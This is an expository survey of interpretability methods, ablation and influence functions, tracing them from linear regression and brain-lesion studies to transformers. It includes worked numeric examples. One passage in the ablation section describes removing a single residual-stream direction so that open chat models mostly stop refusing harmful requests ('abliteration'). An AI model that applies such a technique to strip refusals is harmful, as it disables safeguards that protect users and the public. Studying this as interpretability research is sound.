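# Analysis methods that outlived the model families they were invented for

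## Methods, findings and the succession of model families

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure fits to data. Because no programmer chooses these numbers, people need analysis methods to find out what a model has learned or why it gives a particular answer. Ablation removes part of a model and measures what changes. Influence functions estimate how the model would differ if one training example had counted for more or less. Curvature analysis examines how the slope of a model's error changes as its weights change, and learning-curve analysis tracks how the error falls as the training data grow. Probing trains a small classifier to predict some property from the numbers a model computes internally, while causal intervention overwrites those numbers and records the effect on the output. All six methods, at least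 in their first forms, are older than the large language models (models that predict text, the basis of today's chatbots) that researchers now use them on.

Influence functions stayed in use over these decades while the models changed several times. They began as a check on linear regression, the fitting of a line or plane to data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to the fit. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, explained that such checks are needed because a few cases can pull the fit so hard that the model reflects their oddities more than the overall relationship between the variables. They worked with 24 data points and 10 parameters. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*,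 computed a descendant of the same formula on language models they had trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, tested the influence function formula on a network of 2,616 parameters that classified handwritten digits. They removed each of the 100 training images with the largest scores in turn, continued training without it, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in error. They also applied the formula to Inception v3, then a state-of-the-art image network, on the task of telling dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped the network recognise one particular fish were photographs of dogs. For a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, similar-looking fish mostly helped and similar-looking dogs mostly hurt.

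Researchers still compute influence functions, although neither result has aged well. Koh and Liang claimed that influence functions stay accurate even as the conditions behind them weaken. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tried a wider range of networks and found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow ones and often wrong for deeper ones. The observation about dogs and fish is presumably still true of Inception v3, but that network is no longer state of the art, and the observation reveals little about a language model.

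### Procedure, assumptions and findings

So did the method survive? That depends on which of three things one means by it.

One part of a method is its procedure, which specifies what to compute and from which parts of the model. The procedure for influence functions computes how a training example pushes the weights, corrects this for the curvature of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and compares the result with the push from the example of interest. It produces a score for any model with weights and a differentiable loss, but what is used on large language models is not quite the same formula. Nobody can compute the correction exactly for a model of that kind, so Sindlinger and colleagues compared three substitutes, the crudest of which leaves the correction out. They also rescaled the pushes to equal length so that a few very large ones would not dominate the scores.

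Koh and Liang assume that training has found the weights that minimise the loss, and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. Under these conditions, the formula approximates leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without one example. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate these assumptions, because developers rarely train them to convergence and their loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses the formula to study how language models learn grammar, acknowledges that for neural networks it approximates a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function.

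A method can run normally even when its assumptions fail. Basu and colleagues used a network small enough to calculate the curvature exactly and changed only its width. As they widened it from 8 units to 50, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects fell from 0.82 to 0.56, though every step of the calculation still ran. The claim that a method carries over to a new kind of model therefore needs evidence both that it runs there and that its results there are valid. Sindlinger and colleagues provide some evidence of validity for language models. They trained one model on a full body of text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a chosen property, such as a reflexive pronoun, then tested whether the formula ranked the removed sentences highest. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property.

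Findings are the claims a method yields about particular models. They may not extend even to a larger model of the same design. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) covers four language models of roughly 810 million to 52 billion parameters, all smaller than the assistant whose answers prompted many of the queries. The patterns varied so much with size that the researchers were unsure how far their conclusions held for the assistant. Researchers dispute how many findings hold across designs.

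The distinction between methods and findings matters to research meant to help make later AI systems safer, because that research is useful only if it still applies to those systems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers have developed and tested current techniques for looking inside models mostly on one design, the transformer. Work tied to that design may no longer apply once another replaces it.

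### The model families

A model family is a group of models that share a basic design. The dates mark when a design appeared or became common. Older families are still in use.

- Linear models (least squares dates from 1805). The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and fitting picks the weights that make the squared error smallest. There is nothing inside except the weights, one for each input.
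- Small feedforward networks (from 1986, when backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust the weights, came into wide use). Each unit adds up the outputs of the layer before it, with weights, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The internal parts are the hidden layers of units between input and output.
- Convolutional networks (late 1980s, and the leading design for images after 2012). Small filters slide across an image and apply the same weights at every position, and pooling layers shrink the result. The filters and the maps of their responses are the internal parts.
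- Recurrent networks (Elman's simple version in 1990, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997). They process a sequence one element at a time and carry a hidden state forward. An LSTM adds gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale how much of the old state to keep, how much new input to let in and how much to pass on.
- Transformers (2017). At each position in a text the network computes a query, a key and a value; an attention head compares the query with the keys of the other positions (in most language models, only the earlier ones) and returns an average of their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Heads and feedforward blocks add their outputs to a running vector at each position, the residual stream.
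- State-space and hybrid models (Mamba, the best known, appeared in December 2023). A state of fixed size moves along the sequence by a linear update, hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the current input and, in Mamba, the matrices A and B themselves depend on that input. Hybrids mix designs, for example by alternating state-space layers with attention layers.
- Diffusion language models (diffusion began with images in 2015 and reached text around 2021). The model starts from noise or blanks and revises many positions at once over repeated passes, where the other language models produce one token after another. A transformer often does the work within each pass, so the parts can be familiar even though the order of computation is not.

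The borders between model families are less sharp than a list suggests. *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2024) rewrites attention, state-space models and a simplified LSTM as the same kind of recurrence, in which a hidden state takes in one input after another. The LSTM fits only without some of its nonlinear functions, and standard attention fits only with a hidden state of infinitely many dimensions. Attention needs the infinite state because a transformer keeps all the earlier positions in its window available, while a state-space model or an LSTM has to compress them into a state of fixed size.

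### Activations, loss, gradient and Hessian

The same few quantities recur in every model family, and a network with two weights is enough to show them. The input x passes through one hidden unit, h = w₁x, and the output is w₂h. The single training example has x = 1 and a target of 2, and the weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3.

The hidden value h = 1 is an activation, the number (in a real network, the vector of numbers) that a part of the network produces for a given input. Unlike weights, activations change with the input, so x = 2 would give h = 2. With h = 1, the output is 3, one too high. The loss, defined as half the squared error, is 0.5.

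The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Here the slope for w₁ is the error times w₂x, or 3, and the slope for w₂ is the error times w₁x, or 1. Training moves the weights against the gradient. A step of one tenth of the gradient changes the weights to 0.7 and 2.9, which brings the output to 2.03 and the loss almost to zero.

The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as each weight moves. At the starting weights, its rows are (9, 4) and (4, 1). Its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its two eigenvectors, are about 10.7 and −0.7. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. The negative one means the loss curves downward in some direction, so the surface is not convex.

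Training to a minimum does not fix this. At w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 the output is exactly right and the gradient is zero, but the Hessian has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), with eigenvalues 5 and 0. One eigenvalue is zero because any two weights whose product is 2 fit equally well, so the minima form a curve. The influence formula needs the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist when an eigenvalue is zero. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) notes the same obstacle for neural networks in general.

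A common remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian; Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their digit network. In the two-weight example, which has one hidden unit, that would make the eigenvalues 5.01 and 0.01. The inverse then exists, but it multiplies anything along the valley floor by 100, and a different constant would give a different factor. A linear regression with two inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, avoids these problems. Its Hessian depends only on the inputs, not the weights, and has an inverse as long as the two inputs are not proportional to each other throughout the data.

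The Hessian's size is a separate difficulty, since a model with n weights has a Hessian with n² entries, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ for 52 billion weights. But most uses need only Hv, the product of the Hessian H and a vector v, which describes how the gradient changes when the weights move in the direction v. Subtracting the gradients at two nearby points along v and dividing by the step size approximates this product. In the example, moving w₁ from 1 to 1.01 and leaving w₂ unchanged, so that v = (1, 0), changes the gradient from (3, 1) to (3.09, 1.0403). Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives (9, 4.03), while the true answer is (9, 4). A smaller step reduces this error, but the computer then loses precision because it subtracts two nearly identical numbers.

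*Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) removed the need to choose a step. Its method differentiates every line of the gradient calculation with respect to movement along v, and computes these derivatives alongside the gradient. In the example, h changes at rate 1 and the output at rate 3, so the error also changes at rate 3. The slope for w₁ is the error times w₂x. Since w₂x is fixed, this slope changes at rate 3 × 3 = 9. The slope for w₂ is the error times h, and both are changing, so it changes at rate 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. The product is therefore (9, 4), computed exactly and without storing the full Hessian.

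The whole calculation takes about as much work as one more gradient. Pearlmutter applied it to backpropagation, recurrent networks and Boltzmann machines (networks of randomly switching units), and credited Werbos and Møller with finding the backpropagation version independently. He also pointed out that repeated products yield the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and, when the Hessian has an inverse, yield that inverse times a vector through conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method.

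In 2017, Koh and Liang used Hessian-vector products to avoid forming and inverting the Hessian, which takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for a model with p parameters and n training examples. With these products, the number of operations needed to score every training example against one test example grows only in proportion to p.

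## Ablation, from brain lesions to attention heads (1929 to 2026)

Physiologists practised ablation on animals long before artificial neural networks existed. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), the psychologist Karl Lashley described destroying parts of rats' cortex, varying the size and location of the damage, and then testing the rats in mazes. A rat's performance depended mainly on how much cortex it had lost and much less on which part, most clearly in the hardest maze. Lashley concluded that for this kind of learning one part of the cortex can do the work of another.

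Walter Hunter, another psychologist, objected a year later that rats find their way using several senses. A larger lesion is likely to damage more of these senses, so performance would fall with the size of the lesion even if every patch of cortex had its own fixed function. The same measurements fit both accounts. A lesion experiment measures what the animal does without a part, and inferring what the part did requires an assumption about how the remaining parts behave.

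Writers usually credit Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, with bringing the word "ablation" into the field, as Paul Cohen and Adele Howe did in 1988. Newell used it in a tutorial on speech recognition that he gave in 1974 and published in 1975. Engineers had built speech systems out of many components and could not tell how much each one contributed. Newell required that the system degrade gracefully, so that it keeps working when a component is missing. If every removal causes total failure, researchers cannot compare the components. Many "ablation studies" in AI papers still follow Newell's use. Developers leave out a design feature, often retrain, and compare scores. When researchers use ablation to analyze a finished model, they usually disable part of it and leave the trained weights unchanged.

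### Damaged networks, 1987 to 2018

Networks that learn their weights often degrade gracefully without being designed to. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk (1987), a small feedforward network that read English text through a window of seven letters and produced the sound of the middle one. They damaged it by adding a random number to every weight. Numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 made little difference, and larger ones worsened the pronunciation gradually. After heavier damage, with numbers up to 1.2 in either direction, the network relearned faster than it had originally learned from the same level of performance. Because the noise affected every weight, the experiment measured the robustness of the whole network and could not show what individual units did.

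Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice came closer to Lashley's procedure in 1991. They trained a recurrent network to turn the letters of 40 short words into features of their meanings, and then damaged one place at a time. They were modelling deep dyslexia, a reading disorder after brain injury in which a patient may say "apricot" for "peach" and also confuse words that look alike. The network made both kinds of error almost wherever it was damaged. Even damage near the output, where the network represented meaning, sometimes produced purely visual errors, so a neurologist could not have reliably inferred the location of the damage from the type of error.

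Whether removing a part is informative also depends on the network's design. Andreas Veit and colleagues (2016) deleted single layers from trained image networks. Accuracy fell to about chance in a conventional convolutional network, where each layer feeds only the next, but hardly changed in a residual network, where layers add their outputs to a running sum. Transformer layers also add their outputs to a running sum, called the residual stream, so transformers meet Newell's condition.

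Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested which units in image networks matter most by zeroing units in a small digit classifier, an 11-layer convolutional network and a 50-layer residual network. For each unit they also computed a selectivity index, (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average activation on the class it responds to most and b is its average on all the others. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. People find selective units easy to interpret, but the index poorly predicted how much accuracy fell when a unit was removed. Networks that had memorised random labels also lost more accuracy from the removals than networks that had learned real ones. Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that removing one unit can barely change overall accuracy yet greatly reduce accuracy on a particular class.

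### Attention heads, 2019

The method needed almost no change for transformers. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed an attention head by multiplying its output by zero. One of their models translated English into French with 16 heads in each attention layer. Of the 96 heads in its encoder, only 8 changed the translation score significantly when removed, and 4 of those raised it. At a significance threshold of 0.01, about one significant result would be expected by chance in 96 tests.

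Most of the translation model's encoder heads are dispensable individually, but most of its heads can't be removed together. Michel and colleagues ranked all heads by how strongly the loss responds to each head's switch, then removed them in order, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of the heads in BERT, a transformer for classifying text, before performance dropped sharply.

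In the same year Elena Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points on the same kind of score. The gap comes at least partly from the procedure. Voita's group let the model go on training while learned gates closed the heads, so the surviving heads could adapt. Michel's group did no retraining. The first experiment measures how many heads a model needs if it may reorganise, and the second how many the existing model uses. (Work on removing single weights by their curvature has the same ambiguity.)

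Neither percentage applies to transformers in general. The French model was most sensitive to removing heads from the layers where the decoder attends to the encoder. Cutting the last of these layers down to one head lowered the model's score by 13.56 points, from 36.05. Most of today's language models have no encoder, so they don't have these layers.

### What to put in place of the removed part

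A network cannot compute with a missing value, so an experimenter who removes a part has to replace its output with something. Using zero, the obvious choice, can give badly misleading results.

Suppose a part outputs 5.2 on half the inputs and 4.8 on the other half, and the next layer has learned to subtract 5 from it, so only the remaining ±0.2 carries information. Setting the part to zero (zero ablation) shifts the result by 5.2 or 4.8, for an average squared error of 25.04. Setting it to its mean of 5 (mean ablation) shifts the result by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04. Nearly all of the zero-ablation error comes from removing a constant, which a developer could restore by changing the next layer's bias. A second part that outputs +1 or −1 equally often has a squared error of 1 under either method. The first part therefore appears about 25 times as important as the second under zero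 ablation, but only 1/25 as important under mean ablation.

Resample ablation replaces the part's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. In the example, the inserted value is right half the time and off by 0.4 otherwise, for an average squared error of 0.08. That is twice the error from inserting the mean, because the resampled value carries information about the wrong input. Inserting the mean has a different weakness, since the part may never output that value. A part that alternates between 0 and 10 has a mean of 5, and the later layers may never have received a 5 in training.

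*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm that ablation does. Deletion is the loss of what the part conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training. The paper uses gradient descent to search for the constant replacement that does the least harm on the task. No method that picks its replacement without looking at the input can do better than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average over the losses of the constants it might pick, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term.

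Li and Janson tested the replacements on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the optimal constant caused 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their reasoning, the excess is all spoofing, so most of the harm measured under zero ablation came from the zero itself.

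The optimal constant also has drawbacks. Finding it requires gradients and a way to score the model on the task, whereas zero ablation only requires the ability to overwrite activations. Because the constant is fitted to the task's own prompts, it can encode whatever those prompts have in common. It also measures how well the model could do without the part, and a cruder replacement may be more useful for studying what happens when the part fails. Two other methods relax the rule that the replacement must not depend on the input. One inserts the activation from a chosen counterfactual input, which comes close to causal intervention. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses the other, which makes a head attend equally to every position up to the current one. The head can then no longer favor some positions over others, but it still passes on an average of the information at those positions.

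### Redundancy

A better replacement value does not help when two parts do the same job. If either part A or part B is enough to produce a behaviour, removing only one has no effect, and an experimenter who tests one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both destroys the behaviour. Hunter's rats are an example, because each of several senses could guide them. If the behaviour instead needs both parts, testing them one at a time overstates their combined effect. Removing either part destroys the whole behaviour, so the two effects add up to twice what there was to lose.

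Testing every combination is out of the question. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

That model has a lot of redundancy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of sentence and measured how far the model scores the right name above the wrong one. Removing the three name movers, the heads that do most to write the right name, took only 0.28 off a margin of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

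A backup component does nothing until the component it backs up is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the undamaged model, it can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects as a component that never does anything, so no score computed from these can distinguish the two. Their method removes the main heads first, then measures how much the effect of removing each other head has grown. This takes two runs for each candidate head, plus two shared ones. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best score from the undamaged model. When they instead began by removing three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is no better than guessing. The method requires knowing the main heads beforehand, and the eight known backups used to test it come from earlier ablation work on the same model.

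### Self-repair in language models

People often recover some function in the weeks or months after a brain injury, as the surviving tissue changes. NETtalk's quick relearning is a rough parallel. Language models are odder because their weights stay fixed, yet later parts of the network make up for a missing part within the same pass over the text.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla series with 1,209 factual prompts. They took the model's top-ranked next word and its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For each layer they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to that logit, with the total effect, which is how far the logit falls when resample ablation disables the layer. The total effect should be at least as large, because later layers also lose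 the input they get from the disabled layer. In most layers it was smaller. When one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more, and late feedforward layers, which normally lower the top-ranked word's logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers these reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The team that first saw backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and might teach it to work without them. But Chinchilla also repairs itself and was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break components by itself, which would favor robust networks, but they call this a conjecture.

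Self-repair is weaker and less consistent outside selected prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while running models on a million tokens of ordinary training text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from word to word. It sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

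Some of the repair comes from rescaling, without any other head or layer being involved. Before computing its final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. A head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream lengthens it, so removing the head shrinks the divisor and increases every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to this rescaling, and found that it depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head, on the words where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in about 91% of cases under resampling and in all cases under zero ablation.

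Researchers disagree about whether self-repair has a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) claim that it does in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from a company laboratory. In a simple example, a model's output is x + f, where x is the part under study and f is the response of the later layers. If f is always −0.7x, the output is 0.3x. Deleting x then changes the output by only 0.3x, although x contributed x directly. This looks like 70% repair, but no later layer has switched on to compensate. The later layers were already cancelling 70% of x, and they stop when x is gone. Ahmad and colleagues call a part that opposes another in this way a counterweight.

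One study varied the strength of ablation to tell a counterweight from a dormant backup. It used pairs of true and false statements that differ in one attribute and set the activation under study to a dose λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 the midpoint between the pair's two values, and −1 the value from the other statement. A backup should do nothing until the signal has dropped far enough, whereas a counterweight should respond linearly. In four chat models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions tested changed steadily with the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two others fairly well.

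The usual ablations each set a dose on this scale, though nobody chooses it. For the part that outputs 5.2 or 4.8, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 and resampling gives 1 or −1, but zero ablation gives −25 when the output is 5.2 and +25 when it is 4.8. Such large doses are also the weak point in the argument of Ahmad and colleagues, who claim a straight-line response only between −1 and 1 and report that it flattens out beyond that range. A zero ablation may fall far outside the range where their law holds. Moreover, three of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small did not follow it. Counterweights probably explain much of what looks like repair, but that does not make the idea of a dormant backup wrong.

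In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, which share their training data and its order. They split the resulting repair into reduced suppression, extra contributions from other parts, and rescaling. In each model they removed enough heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it, while the 12-billion-parameter model lost about 0.38. The small model normally suppresses the right name by about 1.1 logits and the large one by 0.2, so the large model has much less suppression to release. Contributions from other heads also shrank with model size. The trend appeared in OPT, another series of transformers, as well. However, the test covers only one task, and a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model showed 70% repair on factual prompts, so repair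 may not always weaken with size.

A related pattern shows up without any damage. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that each layer tends to write a vector that partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed the output, the next layer in some cases wrote in the direction of the removed output instead. They found the cancelling in five of seven series of open models, including Llama and Gemma, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Since researchers first saw backup heads in GPT-2, this cancelling cannot be the general cause of self-repair. The names and number of the backup heads are likewise findings about a single model.

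### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use ablation on language models mostly to check claims they reached by other methods. Barez and colleagues list causal verification as a separate stage in the study of circuits, the sets of parts that together produce a behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable the rest of the model to see whether the circuit is enough, or disable the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears. Self-repair weakens the second test in particular. When Gong and colleagues added the heads they had recovered to the GPT-2 small circuit, a measure of its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24. Their additions also outperformed random ones on eight other transformers.

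Gupta and colleagues also applied their accounting to compression, in which developers shrink models by storing weights at lower precision or removing heads. In the smallest Pythia model, ten heads stored crudely at 4 bits lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54. A test on a small model can therefore make compression look safer than it would be on a large one.

Ablation can also change a model permanently. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that in 13 open chat models, refusing harmful requests depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. For a vector x and a direction r of length 1, they replaced x with x − (r·x)r, which sets the component along r to zero, and the models mostly stopped refusing. By 2025 the practice was known as "abliteration". Thomas Marshall, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose (2024) pointed out that zero need not be the neutral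 value along such a direction, just as it is not for a part that always outputs about 5. They controlled refusals more precisely by allowing for an offset.

Researchers still don't agree on what value should replace an ablated component's output. In 2026 Gupta and colleagues zeroed attention heads, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations between paired prompts, so their figures for how much a model compensates for the change are not on the same scale.

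## Influence functions, from robust statistics to language models (1974 to 2026)

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot ruin. In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel described the influence curve, which shows how fast an estimate such as the mean moves when a small proportion ε of extra data is added at a single value x, as ε grows from zero. For the mean the rate is x minus the mean, so a point far enough away can move the mean by any amount. For the median the rate depends only on which side of the median x lies, not on how far away it is.

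Hampel used the curve to compare estimates. Dennis Cook used the same idea in 1977 to compare data points within one regression, and did so again with Sanford Weisberg in a 1980 paper and a 1982 book. Koh and Liang credit the 1982 book for the formula they brought to neural networks in 2017.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose training picks the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). If one example z gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so setting ε = −1/n removes z.

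The new minimum depends on ε, so call it θ̂(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term changes at the rate H · dθ̂/dε, where H is the Hessian of R at θ̂. The second contributes ∇L(z, θ̂), plus a piece multiplied by ε, which vanishes. What remains is H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and solving it gives the influence of z on the parameters:

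dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying this by −1/n gives an estimate of how the parameters would change if z were removed from the training data. The gradient describes how hard z pushes on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian describes how far they move in response. If the average loss curves steeply in some direction, a small move makes the model fit the other examples much worse, so the parameters barely move. In a nearly flat direction, the same push moves them much further.

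Most users care about a prediction more than about the parameters. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example changes at the rate

−∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

which is the slope of the test loss multiplied by the influence on the parameters. Any other differentiable function of the parameters can take the place of the test loss.

The derivation requires θ̂ to be a true minimum and H to be invertible. It also assumes that the rate of change at ε = 0 stays the same all the way to ε = −1/n, an assumption that can fail even in a model with one parameter.

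### Leverage and masking

Fitting the line y = θx by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 8) gives θ̂ = Σxy/Σx² = 46/30 = 1.533. The first three points lie on y = x and the last is an outlier. With ½(y − θx)² as the loss, the Hessian is the average of x², which is 7.5. At x = 4 the line predicts 6.133, which is 1.867 too low, so the gradient for the outlier is −1.867 × 4 = −7.467. The outlier's influence on θ̂ is 7.467/7.5 = 0.996, and multiplying by −1/4 gives a predicted change of −0.249 on deletion. Refitting without the outlier gives θ̂ = 14/14 = 1, a change of −0.533, so the predicted change has the right sign but is less than half the actual size.

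The influence function estimate falls short because it uses the Hessian of the full data, where Σx² is 30. Without the outlier, Σx² is only 14, so removing it changes the fit much more than the formula predicts. Statisticians call a point's share of Σx² its leverage, which is 16/30 for the outlier. In linear regression, dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives the exact change, −0.249/(14/30) = −0.533. The point (1, 1) has a leverage of only 1/30, so the formula's prediction of 0.0178 is close to the true change of 0.0184.

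With several inputs, the leverages of all the points add up to the number of parameters. Cook and Weisberg had 10 parameters and 24 data points, so the average leverage was 0.42, and the uncorrected formula would have missed about two fifths of a typical point's effect. If a linear regression has as many parameters as independent data points, every leverage is 1 and the correction divides by zero. Neural networks are not linear regressions, but they often have more parameters than training examples, so this limit is relevant to them. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, adds to the Hessian and so lowers every leverage.

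Cook's distance, introduced in 1977, includes the leverage correction. It squares the exact change in the parameters when a point is deleted, then scales the result by the spread of the inputs and the noise in the data. In the example, the outlier scores 3.43 and the next highest point, (3, 3), scores 0.63. Because of this correction, all four scores can be calculated from a single fit.

The example also shows that a prediction about test loss can be accurate because two errors nearly cancel. On a new point (5, 5), the fitted line has a loss of 3.56. The formula predicts that deleting the outlier will lower this loss by 3.32, and the true reduction is 3.56. The formula underestimates how far θ moves, which makes the predicted reduction too small. It also treats the test loss as a straight line, although the loss curve flattens towards its minimum, which makes the predicted reduction too large.

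Deleting points one at a time can understate the influence of similar outliers, and no correction fixes this. Adding a second copy of the outlier (4, 8) changes the fit to 78/46 = 1.696. Deleting either copy then changes the fit by only −0.162, because the other remains, while deleting both changes it by −0.696. Each outlier now looks less than a third as influential as the single one did, even though the line fits the good points worse than before. Statisticians call this masking, and redundant attention heads cause the same problem in ablation. The influence formula cannot reveal it either, because it estimates a group's effect by summing the estimates for its members, which here gives −0.212 instead of −0.696.

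### Neural networks, 2017

Few people in machine learning used influence functions before 2017. Koh and Liang made them practical to compute, partly by choosing the order of multiplication. They first calculate H⁻¹∇L(z_test), a single vector for each test example, and then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example, so they need the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ only once per test example.

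To get that vector they used Hessian-vector products, either within conjugate gradients or in a random procedure that is faster on large datasets. The random procedure uses the matrix version of the series 1/0.5 = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The terms are powers of I − H, where I is the identity matrix, and the series converges to H⁻¹ once the loss is scaled so that no eigenvalue of H exceeds 1. Each step adds a term using one Hessian-vector product, which can be estimated from a randomly drawn training example instead of the whole dataset. Ten runs of 5,000 steps each, 50,000 in total, gave accurate results on a dataset of 55,000 images.

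They compared the estimates with retraining on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with 7,840 parameters here, the predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely for the 500 most influential images. For a support vector machine, the formula considerably overestimated the effects. Its loss consists of two straight pieces joined at a corner, so the second derivative is zero on both pieces, however close an example is to the corner. When they rounded off the corner slightly, only for the influence calculation, the correlation with retraining rose to 0.95.

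The inverse Hessian turned out to be essential. Without it, the influence score measures little more than how much the training and test examples resemble each other. In a classifier that separated ones from sevens, leaving it out made every training seven appear to help with a test seven, although many of them hurt. This happened because pixel values are never negative and any two images overlap somewhat.

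Koh and Liang tested influence functions on hospital records by deliberately causing a model to make errors and then tracing them to the training data. From a set of 20,000 diabetic patients, they removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, of whom three had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children. Its coefficients did not make the cause clear, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated influences for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

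That model was also a logistic regression. The Inception network in the comparison of dogs and fish was effectively one too, because Koh and Liang froze every layer except the last, which left a linear classifier on fixed features. Their evidence for a network with every layer trained was the small digit classifier, with its correlation of 0.86. That network had not converged, since another 500,000 training steps lowered its loss from 0.14 to 0.12, and its Hessian was not positive definite without damping. To measure the true effect of removing an image, they continued training for 30,000 steps from the existing weights instead of retraining from random ones. A later study showed how much the result depends on that choice.

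### The fragility dispute, 2020 to 2023

Basu and colleagues tested how far the result for the small digit network extends. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each, because a network for it is small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the estimated and actual effects of the most influential sixth of the training flowers. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained with weight decay, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97. Without weight decay it was 0.508, and they had to add damping of 0.001 because the Hessian had no inverse.

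The estimates worsened as networks became deeper or wider. Basu and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, and proposed that steeper curvature makes the first-order approximation less accurate. Approximating the inverse Hessian made only a marginal difference on the Iris dataset, so it was not the main source of error. On larger networks, accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of test example. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, even the retraining results were noisy, so there was no reliable baseline for judging the estimates.

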